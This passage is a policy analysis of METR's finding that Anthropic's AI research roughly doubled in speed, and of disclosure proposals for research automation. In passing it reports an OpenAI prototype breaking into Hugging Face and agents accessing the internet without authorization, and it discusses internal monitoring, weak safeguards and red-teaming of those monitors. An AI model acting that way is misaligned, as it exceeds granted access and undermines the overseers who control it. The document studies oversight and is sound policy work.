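The timing supports METR's distinction between what started the acceleration and what sustains it. The index turned upwards around October 2025, yet Anthropic's own ratings show Claude leading under 1% of the company's research work as late as February 2026. Claude was already helping in smaller ways, but it seems unlikely that AI was the main cause of the initial acceleration. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and thinks AI's contribution has grown since.

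Even in October 2026, AI contributed mostly by assisting people. Staff told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". The finding is therefore about people working faster with AI, which is still some way from a research loop that runs without them.

#### Why METR gave little weight to staff polls

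In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. This was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that people had answered with little effort, and that speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

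The two numbers can be partly reconciled. If labour and computing power each had an exponent of one half, as in the earlier example, 12 times as much labour on the same chips would yield about 3.5 times as much research, which is still well above 1.9. Either the employees exaggerated or something other than labour limits the company more than the example allows, and we can't tell which from the polls.

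METR had reasons to doubt survey evidence before it arrived at Anthropic. In a survey about AI use, METR (2026) found that participants reported a median threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of their work. METR had expected speed gains to overstate gains in value. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

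#### How the estimate could be wrong

METR lists reasons the true acceleration could be higher or lower than estimated. It would be higher if recent signs of still faster growth are real, or if the index has understated how much more useful the models have become. It would be lower if gains on tasks with checkable answers don't carry over to other work.

Growth in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal rate was 1.3 times what METR measured then, the acceleration would shrink from 1.9 to about 1.5, and some of the change would be a recovery to that normal rate.

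METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. It was not confident in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and an outside team that stayed for four weeks might have reached a different conclusion.

### Why outsiders could not see the acceleration

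As of August 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's index of public models had risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Someone without inside information could reasonably have concluded that automation was not yet making much difference.

Part of the gap comes from what the two indexes track. The best public score can come from any developer, so one company can speed up while that score keeps rising at its old pace, especially if the company started behind. But much of the gap comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic gave METR data on three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, so they are the most recent points on the graph.

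According to thezvi, one could still argue from the public models alone that Mythos was a single step up and that progress otherwise continued at the same rate. The unreleased models make that argument much harder because they continue the steep part of the line after Mythos. They also raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Three models are a small sample, though, and a weak Model 5 could make the line look flatter again.

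Anthropic's written statements showed a similar gap. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's calculation that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied 1.97. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

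"Less than two" was a fair summary of a central estimate just below two, but someone outside the company could have read it as 1.2. Publishing the estimate with its range would have prevented this misreading without revealing any training method.

The November result surprised well-informed people. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. thezvi was less surprised because leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI had been publicly warning of this. But warnings from a company that is raising money are hard to interpret, so the same claim from METR changed more minds.

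### What public evidence has added since

METR published tests of public models on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added to METR's measurements of "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The update includes much longer tasks than the original set and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

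Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Designing good evaluations is part of AI research, so this failure is relevant to how much of that research AI can take over. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

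These results neither confirm nor refute the doubling at Anthropic, because they come from public models and do not measure any company's rate of progress. They do support METR's warning that its estimate applies to well-specified tasks. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so a company's models can improve quickly at coding and mathematics while remaining poor at choosing what to study.

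OpenAI published figures on its own research the same month. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

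OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical and output doesn't fall in exact proportion to headcount, but 1.7 is far below the 12 times in Anthropic's polls. Researchers may think harder when asked what they would give up than when answering a Slack poll.

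Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also uses the figures from OpenAI and Google. Naam argues that on real work inside these companies, AI handles much shorter tasks than benchmark trends predict. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. He uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released equally detailed data.

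His evidence is a good reason not to read METR's result as a doubling in everything Anthropic's models can do. But it concerns other companies, and a task too messy for an agent to finish alone may still go much faster with the agent's help. A record of completed research at Anthropic, measured the same way before and after October 2025, would be better evidence. McCandlish promised on 5 November that the company would soon publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing.

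### Embedded evaluators and external auditors

Anthropic continued training models after METR's visit ended in October. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's staff, systems and records, could keep the measurements up to date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, considered models as they stood on 15 July and found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. By the time METR published the review, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

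Earlier access was also temporary. In a month-long pilot assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Each participating company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chains of thought, the working text it produces before an answer. A team that stays can track the same measures across models and will notice if a company quietly changes how it calculates them.

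In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded third-party evaluators whether or not other companies did the same. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. McCandlish says METR's assessment began well before Amodei's commitment and is separate from it, but he cites the assessment as an example of why evaluators are useful.

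METR had complete freedom to reach its own conclusions, according to McCandlish, and could publish the most general ones. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's consent. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Without that right, readers would have had no way to know how much evidence was missing.

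Continuing access does not by itself improve these terms. If an evaluator sees everything but can publish only what the company approves, the public may learn no more than it would from a visitor. Long stays also bring evaluators closer to the people they assess, which can quickly create a conflict of interest, as the job offer to a member of METR's team shows. Because the commitments are voluntary, evaluators can stay and publish only on terms the company agrees to.

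The White House accord of 29 September takes a different approach to outside scrutiny. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire their auditors.

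An external auditor need not do what METR did, because an auditor can check whether a company follows its internal controls without measuring how fast research is going or how much of it AI performs. To cover automated research, the auditor's instructions would have to include both measurements and grant access to unreleased models and training records.

Companies also hire and pay their financial auditors, but the law sets standards for those audits and requires listed companies to publish the auditor's opinion. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so an AI company would face no penalty under it for missing the December deadline or keeping its auditor's findings to itself.

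## Why developers withhold evidence of research speed-ups

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Before the public version came out, Anthropic cut a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give away commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that METR is worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

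### What readers can still check

The known redactions mostly concern the causes of the acceleration. In its full analysis, METR estimated how much computing power, data and better algorithms had each contributed. The public version rules out faster growth in training compute as a cause but doesn't give the full breakdown. Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi. METR says it cannot clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic asked it to hide.

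Outsiders can partly check the size of the acceleration. Anthropic had already published its own estimates in system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models. The estimated speed-up was at least 1.5 times in the card for Opus 5.5 and, according to Infobae, 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. Anyone can apply Epoch AI's formula to the scores of released models and see whether the result is similar. If Anthropic releases the three newest models METR used, outsiders can test those too, although further training may have changed them by then.

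Outsiders cannot reproduce METR's reasoning about what caused the acceleration or what will happen over the next twelve months, which are probably the parts governments need most. If a few one-off improvements caused the doubling, it may fade, but if AI labour caused it, each better model could speed up work on the next. Publishing the evidence might not settle the question, since METR's and Anthropic's own researchers are unsure how to interpret it, but readers could at least see what those researchers are unsure about.

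### Rivals, states and regulators

Anthropic's two reasons usually justify withholding the same information, because a method that speeds up a competitor's research also helps that competitor win customers. Some information, though, could be withheld only for the commercial reason. Figures on how often Claude's mistakes get past human reviewers, for example, might embarrass Anthropic but would hardly help anyone train a better model.

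Developers have a strong argument for withholding what caused a research speed-up, because it could give competitors a roadmap. Most research ideas fail, so one sentence naming the method behind a large gain could save a competitor months of experiments. The argument is weaker for withholding the total size of the speed-up. It also weakens over time because competitors may find the same methods themselves, so Anthropic could set a date for reviewing each redaction.

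The argument also rests on the assumption that faster progress by other developers is worse than faster progress by Anthropic. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its competitors can make the same argument, so if regulators accepted it as sufficient, no developer would have to explain its progress.

Foreign governments are a separate concern. In its stock market filing, Anthropic warns that nation-states, hackers working for them, or insiders could gain access to its confidential data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A spy might take a job there under a false identity, or somebody might put pressure on an employee. Redacting a public report avoids giving the contents away, though it does little against a state that can steal the full version. The concern also applies to reports that a company files confidentially with its own government,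 because each extra copy could be stolen.

There is no direct evidence that Anthropic cut anything to avoid regulation. Its chief executive has publicly asked the whole industry to slow down, which draws attention to the company. But according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company will slow down only if its competitors do too. A company with that policy might welcome rules for everyone and still dislike evidence that singles it out. The public risk report in August understated the acceleration, which is consistent with this motive but also with ordinary caution about an uncertain estimate.

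Duties that depend on a measurement can discourage a company from measuring at all. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it. A developer in this position has a reason to choose a vague measure or to measure late, because it doesn't have to redact evidence it hasn't collected.

A company can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR found that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence that Anthropic only summarised, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. The report contained no specific redactions, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out. METR still concluded in its original review that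 the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. A rule requiring companies to justify redactions would not have applied to the missing evidence.

### The incentive to exaggerate

Developers also have reasons to make their progress look faster than it is. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026, while preparing to go public, Anthropic published figures on how much of its code Claude writes. The same post urged an industry-wide pause. On thezvi's reading of the filing, recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. An investor who believes this will see faster research as very good news.

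Evidence of fast progress could help Anthropic reassure investors. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that some investors cut their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion in a week, after it disclosed some financial details. Fast progress probably helps with recruitment too, since many researchers would like to work where the models are improving fastest.

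A company benefits when a large speed-up figure is published without its causes, because investors learn that its research is going fast and rivals don't learn how. This is a reason to be more careful with figures that companies produce themselves, especially if a company gives investors a more impressive picture than it gives readers of its risk reports. It is not a reason to doubt METR's figure, which METR reached independently.

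### What securities law requires

Anthropic made its registration statement (Form S-1) public on 26 October 2026. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* gave the week before Thanksgiving as the earliest likely date for the listing. A listed US company must publish annual and quarterly reports and disclose certain events on Form 8-K within four business days.

Much of this depends on what is "material". *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) explains two Supreme Court tests. Under *TSC v. Northway*, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson*, the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If an accident in automated research had a 10% chance of cutting Anthropic's value by 30%, the expected loss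 at a $1.5 trillion valuation would be $45 billion. Courts don't apply the test as a formula, but Anthropic would have trouble arguing that such a risk was too small to matter. It would also have trouble calling research speed immaterial if its business plan depends on it.

But a company generally has to disclose a material fact only if a specific rule requires it, or if leaving it out would make something the company has said misleading. No item on Form 8-K requires a developer to report how fast its research is going. Securities law is therefore better at punishing exaggeration than at forcing disclosure. It could still apply to half-truths. If Anthropic were listed and told the public that its speed-up was below two while privately thinking it might well be above two, shareholders could argue that it had misled them.

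The filing does mention research automation. According to CBS News, Anthropic warns that models which help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. Anthropic also warns that AI-assisted research could advance capabilities faster than its safety measures, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*. These warnings describe possibilities and give no rate or date, although Anthropic filed them three days before METR finished an assessment that found the acceleration already under way. In the draft, Anthropic also called safety work "resource-intensive" but gave no figure for its spending, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

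Companies' disclosures about AI are often vague. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 and found that they dealt almost exclusively with commercial matters such as licensing agreements and financial results. They propose a dedicated 8-K item for AI incidents, such as major outages and systematic model failures, and an annual section on AI strategy, governance and risk, modelled on the 2023 rules for cyberattacks. They want companies to report effects on operations, customers and finances rather than "abstract capabilities", so a company whose research doubled in speed without an incident might have nothing to file under the new item. The annual section would be a better place to report the speed-up.

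Securities law will soon cover most of the large US developers. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are already listed. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, and Saini and Wang expect OpenAI to list by early 2027. But materiality depends on the size of the company, so a speed-up that transforms Anthropic's prospects may be much less material to Alphabet, which also has a search business.

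The rules also protect investors, whose interests may differ from the public's. A risk that falls mainly on other people is material only to the extent that it could cost the company money. Even a worried Anthropic shareholder could do little except sell, because a single share controlled by the company's founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

### Would compulsory sharing weaken the race?

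A proposal called internal model transparency would deliberately make disclosure disadvantageous to developers. Once a developer started using a model internally, it would also have to offer that model to researchers at other developers.

Suppose one company is best at coding and another has the best scientific data. At present, the first can use its coding model to speed up its research, build a better science model and beat the second company at science. Under the proposal, the second company would get the coding model too, and with its superior data it would probably build the better science model. Companies would then have less reason to invest in automating research, because they could let another company pay for it. A regulator would not have to decide which models are dangerous. Outsiders could also test internal models, including ones like the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging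 Face.

The proposal would probably speed up research before slowing it down. Companies that are behind would get a better tool immediately, while the leader's weaker incentive to invest would affect only its later investments. That incentive might not weaken much, since coding models also earn a great deal of money from customers. If full automation is only a year or two away, the early speed-up could be the only effect that matters. It would also leave more companies near the frontier, which would make any later agreement to slow down harder to reach.

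Sharing a model reveals less than publishing the methods behind it, so McCandlish's roadmap objection is weaker here. But a competitor could train its own model on the shared model's answers. Chinese developers could keep automating their research if only US companies had to share. Staff at several more companies would also use each new US model, which would give foreign intelligence services more people to recruit.

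Companies could evade the rule by charging absurd prices or offering a weakened version. They could also dispute whether a research prototype with only a few users, like OpenAI's, counts as in internal use.

Giving access only to independent evaluators would allow outside testing without helping companies that are behind. But it would not reduce the incentive to race, because the plan reduces that incentive only if competitors benefit. The case for evaluator access is strong, but compulsory sharing between competitors is justified only if companies cut their investment soon enough to offset the initial boost from sharing.

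### Who should see the evidence

Anyone can read a public summary, so it can include only what is safe for competitors to see. The company also chooses the wording, so it would help to have an outside assessor compare the public and private versions, as METR did with Anthropic's August report.

Assessors can see much more, though their terms of access vary widely. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and broad access to its systems. This arrangement, which is separate from the November assessment, excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge publicly without revealing the redacted content. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's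 three access tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

An assessor's conclusion is useful even if the evidence stays private, provided the assessor is sometimes willing to disagree with the developer. METR agreed with an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk but not with the February case on automated research. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors, and the public gets only one team's interpretation of ambiguous evidence. Having a second team study the same material without knowing METR's conclusion would show how much the result depends on the assessor.

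Confidential filings would mostly resolve the commercial and roadmap objections, because officials don't build competing models. A government could also compare several developers, which METR could not do from inside one company. The risk of theft would remain, and the developers would have more reason to worry about regulation. The government would have to hire people who can interpret evidence that left METR's and Anthropic's researchers uncertain.

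## Proposals to make developers report research automation

In 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed that AI developers make confidential filings to the federal government. Two members of Congress, a think tank and a team of researchers also made reporting proposals that year. Of the four proposals, only ARI's would compel developers to report how much of their research is done by AI.

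### Quarterly filings to the government

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* covers developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Only the largest training runs reach that size today. ARI wants the regulator to revise the computing threshold regularly, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. Automated research could produce such methods faster, so the threshold may go out of date most quickly during the period when the filings are most important.

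Each covered developer would report on its research automation every quarter. If it discovered a material change between reports, it would have to file again within four business days. ARI took this schedule from the quarterly reports and 8-K filings of US securities law. Congress would set broad categories of information to report, and the regulator would write the measurement rules and deadlines.

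The filings would rest on figures that an examiner can check against records, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. A developer could add its own estimates, for example of how many hours of a researcher's time the AI's work is worth, but only as a supplement. It would also report what share of the autonomous outputs a person had examined, and whether its oversight met four conditions:

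- People can and do step in before AI output enters the wider research.
- Supervisors receive outputs slowly enough to assess each automated action.
- Supervisors have the information and resources to verify that the system is safe.
- The review rules give people real control over the AI's decisions.

The second condition could be impossible to meet. Anthropic's monitor checked more than a billion agent actions in August, and although not all of them were research, no staff could assess every action at that rate. Unless the regulator defined an action as something larger, such as a finished experiment, developers would fail the test from the first quarter.

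The government would keep most filings confidential and exempt trade secrets from freedom of information requests. The public would get summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, and an annual report that combines the developers' data.

A developer would face penalties for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep the required records, though ARI doesn't suggest amounts. The developer could correct honest mistakes without punishment, and the government could never penalise it for a truthful disclosure alone. This only partly removes the incentive not to measure research automation, because a truthful filing could still lead to an examination or stricter reporting duties. Each developer's safety framework would also have to set thresholds for automated research and state what the company will do if it reaches them, so a filing could show that the company was due to respond.

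DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on an ARI disclosure framework in late October, while Jay Clayton's federal task force was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers. In its plan, ARI describes what a law should do and leaves the statutory wording to legislators.

### Questions attached to voluntary testing

Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, took a narrower approach in the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026). Their bill would work through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluation body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Before CAISI tests an unreleased model, the government and the developer sign a memorandum of understanding. The bill would forbid the director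 of NIST from signing one with a frontier developer unless it met two conditions.

The first condition is that the developer must tell the director, on request, how much AI was involved in building the model. Under the bill, the director could ask, for example, for any metric the company keeps in the ordinary course of business, an estimate of how much AI did without human review, and the method behind that estimate. The second condition is that the evaluation must test whether the model can do AI research by itself. The director would also have to assess trends in AI capabilities, including this capability.

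The bill sets no reporting schedule, doesn't require publication and contains no penalty. Lying to the director could still be a crime, because a general federal statute covers knowingly false statements to government agencies. A developer that didn't answer would break its agreement, but the bill specifies no consequence for that. Harrigan's office said that taking part in NIST evaluations would remain voluntary and that companies would face no new mandates, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

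A developer that disliked the questions could therefore refuse to have its model tested, and CAISI would get neither test results nor answers. That seems unlikely to happen often at present. ARI notes that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases on unspecified criteria, so developers have good reason to cooperate with government evaluators. They would have much less reason to do so under a later administration that freely allowed releases.

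In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the Office of Rep. George Whitesides justified the bill partly by citing the attack on Hugging Face, which no federal agency had seen coming. The bill would probably not have helped, because its questions apply only to models that go through "pre-deployment evaluation", and a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release drove the attack. But the bill doesn't define deployment. If CAISI counted internal use as deployment, it could ask about such prototypes, provided the developer agreed to submit them.

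H.R. 10180 was introduced in the House on 27 August and referred to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, according to OurCongress' *To amend the National Institute of Standards and Technology Act*. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* showed no further progress for the bill in September. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the same committee approved eleven other AI bills in July and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

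### Public figures by choice, risk reports by law

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote its August report in response to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. The report recommends that companies publish figures on automation voluntarily and that Congress require disclosure only about risks.

The voluntary part covers measures of models' general capability, their skill at AI research, and how much each company has automated its own research. Companies would publish how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments and how much to human-designed ones. They would also report how often people review or intervene in each type of task, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. IFP doesn't set a schedule for publishing this information.

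IFP thinks worries about rivals are manageable, except over details of new breakthroughs, because the leading US and Chinese companies probably already know most of the industry-wide technical facts. It also thinks the public interest in each company's automation outweighs commercial sensitivity. Although that argument supports a legal mandate, IFP recommends against one for these figures. This choice fits its criteria for early policy, which are that a measure should impose little burden if the risks turn out to be small and should not create a regulatory body that someone could misuse.

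IFP draws on existing bills for the compulsory part. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they review risk assessments before using a model internally. Developers would also have to send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. None of these duties includes reporting a figure for research automation.

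Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act comes closer to making developers report research automation. It would give them seven days to report certain dangerous discoveries to the Commerce Department, including evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI on its own, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. In the most serious cases, the department would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders. For internal models, IFP quotes the condition that the model showed this ability "when unprompted". Agents that do research because employees told them to would probably not meet that condition, however much research they did.

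IFP also wants a law requiring developers to publish their model behaviour specifications, the documents that describe the values and rules a model should follow. No existing bill would require this, so Congress would need a new one.

The penalties for a false or missing report would depend on which bill became law, and that is uncertain. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, but she had not published the revised text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any of these bills that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but the party has not decided how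 to handle AI. The Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, wants one committee from both chambers to be responsible for addressing the dangers of automated AI research. To protect their own jurisdictions, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a House select committee on AI.

### What to ask about internal models

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) lists questions that developers could answer voluntarily or regulators could include in compulsory reports. The questions apply to any model that a company uses for sensitive internal work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems. Other researchers usually limit the term "internal deployment" to models that only the developer can use. Under that definition, a company could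 stop reporting on a model after releasing it to the public, even if the company still used it for AI research.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main costs | How to reduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on AI research benchmarks; share of internal computing they use | Reveals strategy and coming models; may push rivals to speed up; hard benchmarks are expensive to run | Publish after a delay or in summary; give regulators the detail |
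| Usage | Which tasks models do; how long they run without human steering; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | Reveals working methods; attracts criticism if oversight is thin | Publish a summary; give trusted evaluators the detail |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and controls; how staff tested them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Could show attackers, or a misaligned model, where the safeguards are weak | Publish training methods; share details of safeguards through secure channels |
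| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to bad behaviour | Embarrassment; less willingness to look for problems; rivals may cite weak rules to excuse their own | Let outsiders review practices in confidence |

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that confidential reports spare a company public embarrassment but don't remove every drawback, since a regulator may still dislike what it reads. They think this drawback is worth accepting because the company also learns of its weaknesses early. For example, METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

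For companies unwilling to answer everything, Charnock and colleagues chose four questions that they think bring large benefits at little cost:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

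A company could answer all four questions without revealing how much of its research AI does. The last question comes closest to revealing this, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that a fuller version that also counted defects might have to stay private. The full list would reveal more about automation because it includes the models' tasks and how long they run without being steered.

Developers would report whenever their internal use changed significantly, or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. They would publish a general report and give a more detailed one to regulators or evaluators such as METR. The framework has no penalties, so a false or missing report would have legal consequences only under some other law. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the questions could be added to laws in California and New York, and to the European Union's code of practice.

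### Whistleblower channels

Each of these proposals relies heavily on what the company chooses to disclose, and often only its employees could contradict its account. In late May 2026, one OpenAI team noticed that agents had accessed the internet without authorization, weeks before the company's leaders understood what was happening.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from May 2025 that IFP supports, would strengthen protection for people who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of the law, or dangers to public safety, public health or national security. ARI wants a statute to protect staff who disclose violations, and would let the regulator examine a company based on those disclosures. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would also require developers to protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*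 (2026).

These protections may not cover an employee who reports only that automation has increased. Doubling AI's share of the research is not illegal or necessarily dangerous, so an employee who told CAISI about it could be breaking a confidentiality agreement with no legal protection. But if the law required the company to report the change and the company hid it, the employee would be disclosing a violation. Mandatory reporting would therefore make whistleblower protections much more useful for disclosures about automation. Companies would also be more careful about what they filed if they knew their employees could safely contradict them.

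The protection will become weaker as automation advances, because fewer people will see the work closely enough to notice that a report is false.

### One developer under the four proposals

Suppose a developer rates its own research on Epoch AI's scale, as Anthropic does. On 1 April 2027, AI leads 15% of the work, and the developer publishes its regular report on internal models. It then starts using a new model internally. On Monday 17 May, it finds that AI now leads 30%. The developer plans to release the new model in September, and CAISI will test it in August.

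Under ARI's plan, the company would first have to decide whether the change was material. If it decided so, the regulator would know by Friday 21 May. If not, the change would appear in the report for April to June. Securities law gives the largest listed companies 40 days after a quarter ends to file their reports. With the same deadline, the regulator would learn of the doubling by 9 August, twelve weeks after the company did.

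Even a filing made on time might not show the doubling. ARI's main measure is the computing power used for "autonomous" work, but on Epoch AI's scale, a person still supervises the tasks that AI leads. If the regulator counted only unsupervised work, the figure could be close to zero both before and after the doubling. The review rate would probably change. If staff kept examining 2,000 outputs a week while the number of outputs rose from 10,000 to 20,000, the rate would fall from 20% to 10%. ARI wants public summaries on oversight, so outsiders might eventually learn that a smaller share of outputs was being reviewed, but not why.

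Under the Monitoring Act, CAISI could find out about the jump in August if it asked. It would do best to ask for the company's regular ratings, which would show the jump, because a single estimate for the whole project could hide it. If the model took six months to develop, three at 15% and three at 30%, the company could truthfully report an average of 22.5%. CAISI's own test might show that the model was good at research, but not how much research the company had given it.

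The public would see IFP's voluntary metrics whenever the company chose to publish them. Under the Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department would receive a report by 24 May, but only if the new model had shown its ability unprompted. The FRONTIER Act's periodic risk summary might mention the change later.

Under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, a company would report by 30 June, 90 days after its last report, or sooner if it considered the change significant. Their list of what to report doesn't include AI's share of the research, so readers would have to infer the change from longer unsteered runs or a lower rate of expert review.

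| Proposal | Who learns first | When | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Federal regulator | 21 May, or about 9 August if the company considers the change immaterial | A definition of "autonomous" that leaves out supervised work |
| Monitoring Act | CAISI | August | The company declines testing, or CAISI doesn't ask |
| IFP, voluntary metrics | The public | Whenever the company publishes | The company prefers not to |
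| IFP, incident law | Department of Commerce | 24 May | Employees prompted the model |
| Charnock and colleagues | The public in outline, regulators or evaluators in detail | By 30 June | The company doesn't adopt the framework |

ARI's plan does best here because only it has both a deadline and a penalty that apply to automation itself. But its advantage depends on how the regulator defines "material". Requiring a filing each time AI's share of the work doubled would work badly. The share of work led by AI at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which would have required at least four filings. From 26% it can double only once more before 100%, so filings would nearly stop just as people were losing their role in the research. Requiring a filing for every ten percentage points would avoid this.

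### Burden, leaks, gaming and expertise

#### Burden

Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the cost of reporting, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process. Anthropic and OpenAI already collect similar data for their own use, and the Monitoring Act starts with metrics that a company already keeps. Reporting significant changes could become a strain if internal models change every few weeks. Charnock and colleagues cite a proposal by Delaney and colleagues that would ease this by requiring a full report after a major jump in capability and letting a company with little to add mostly reaffirm its last one. ARI would also limit the burden by covering only a handful of rich developers, and its system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

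#### Leaks

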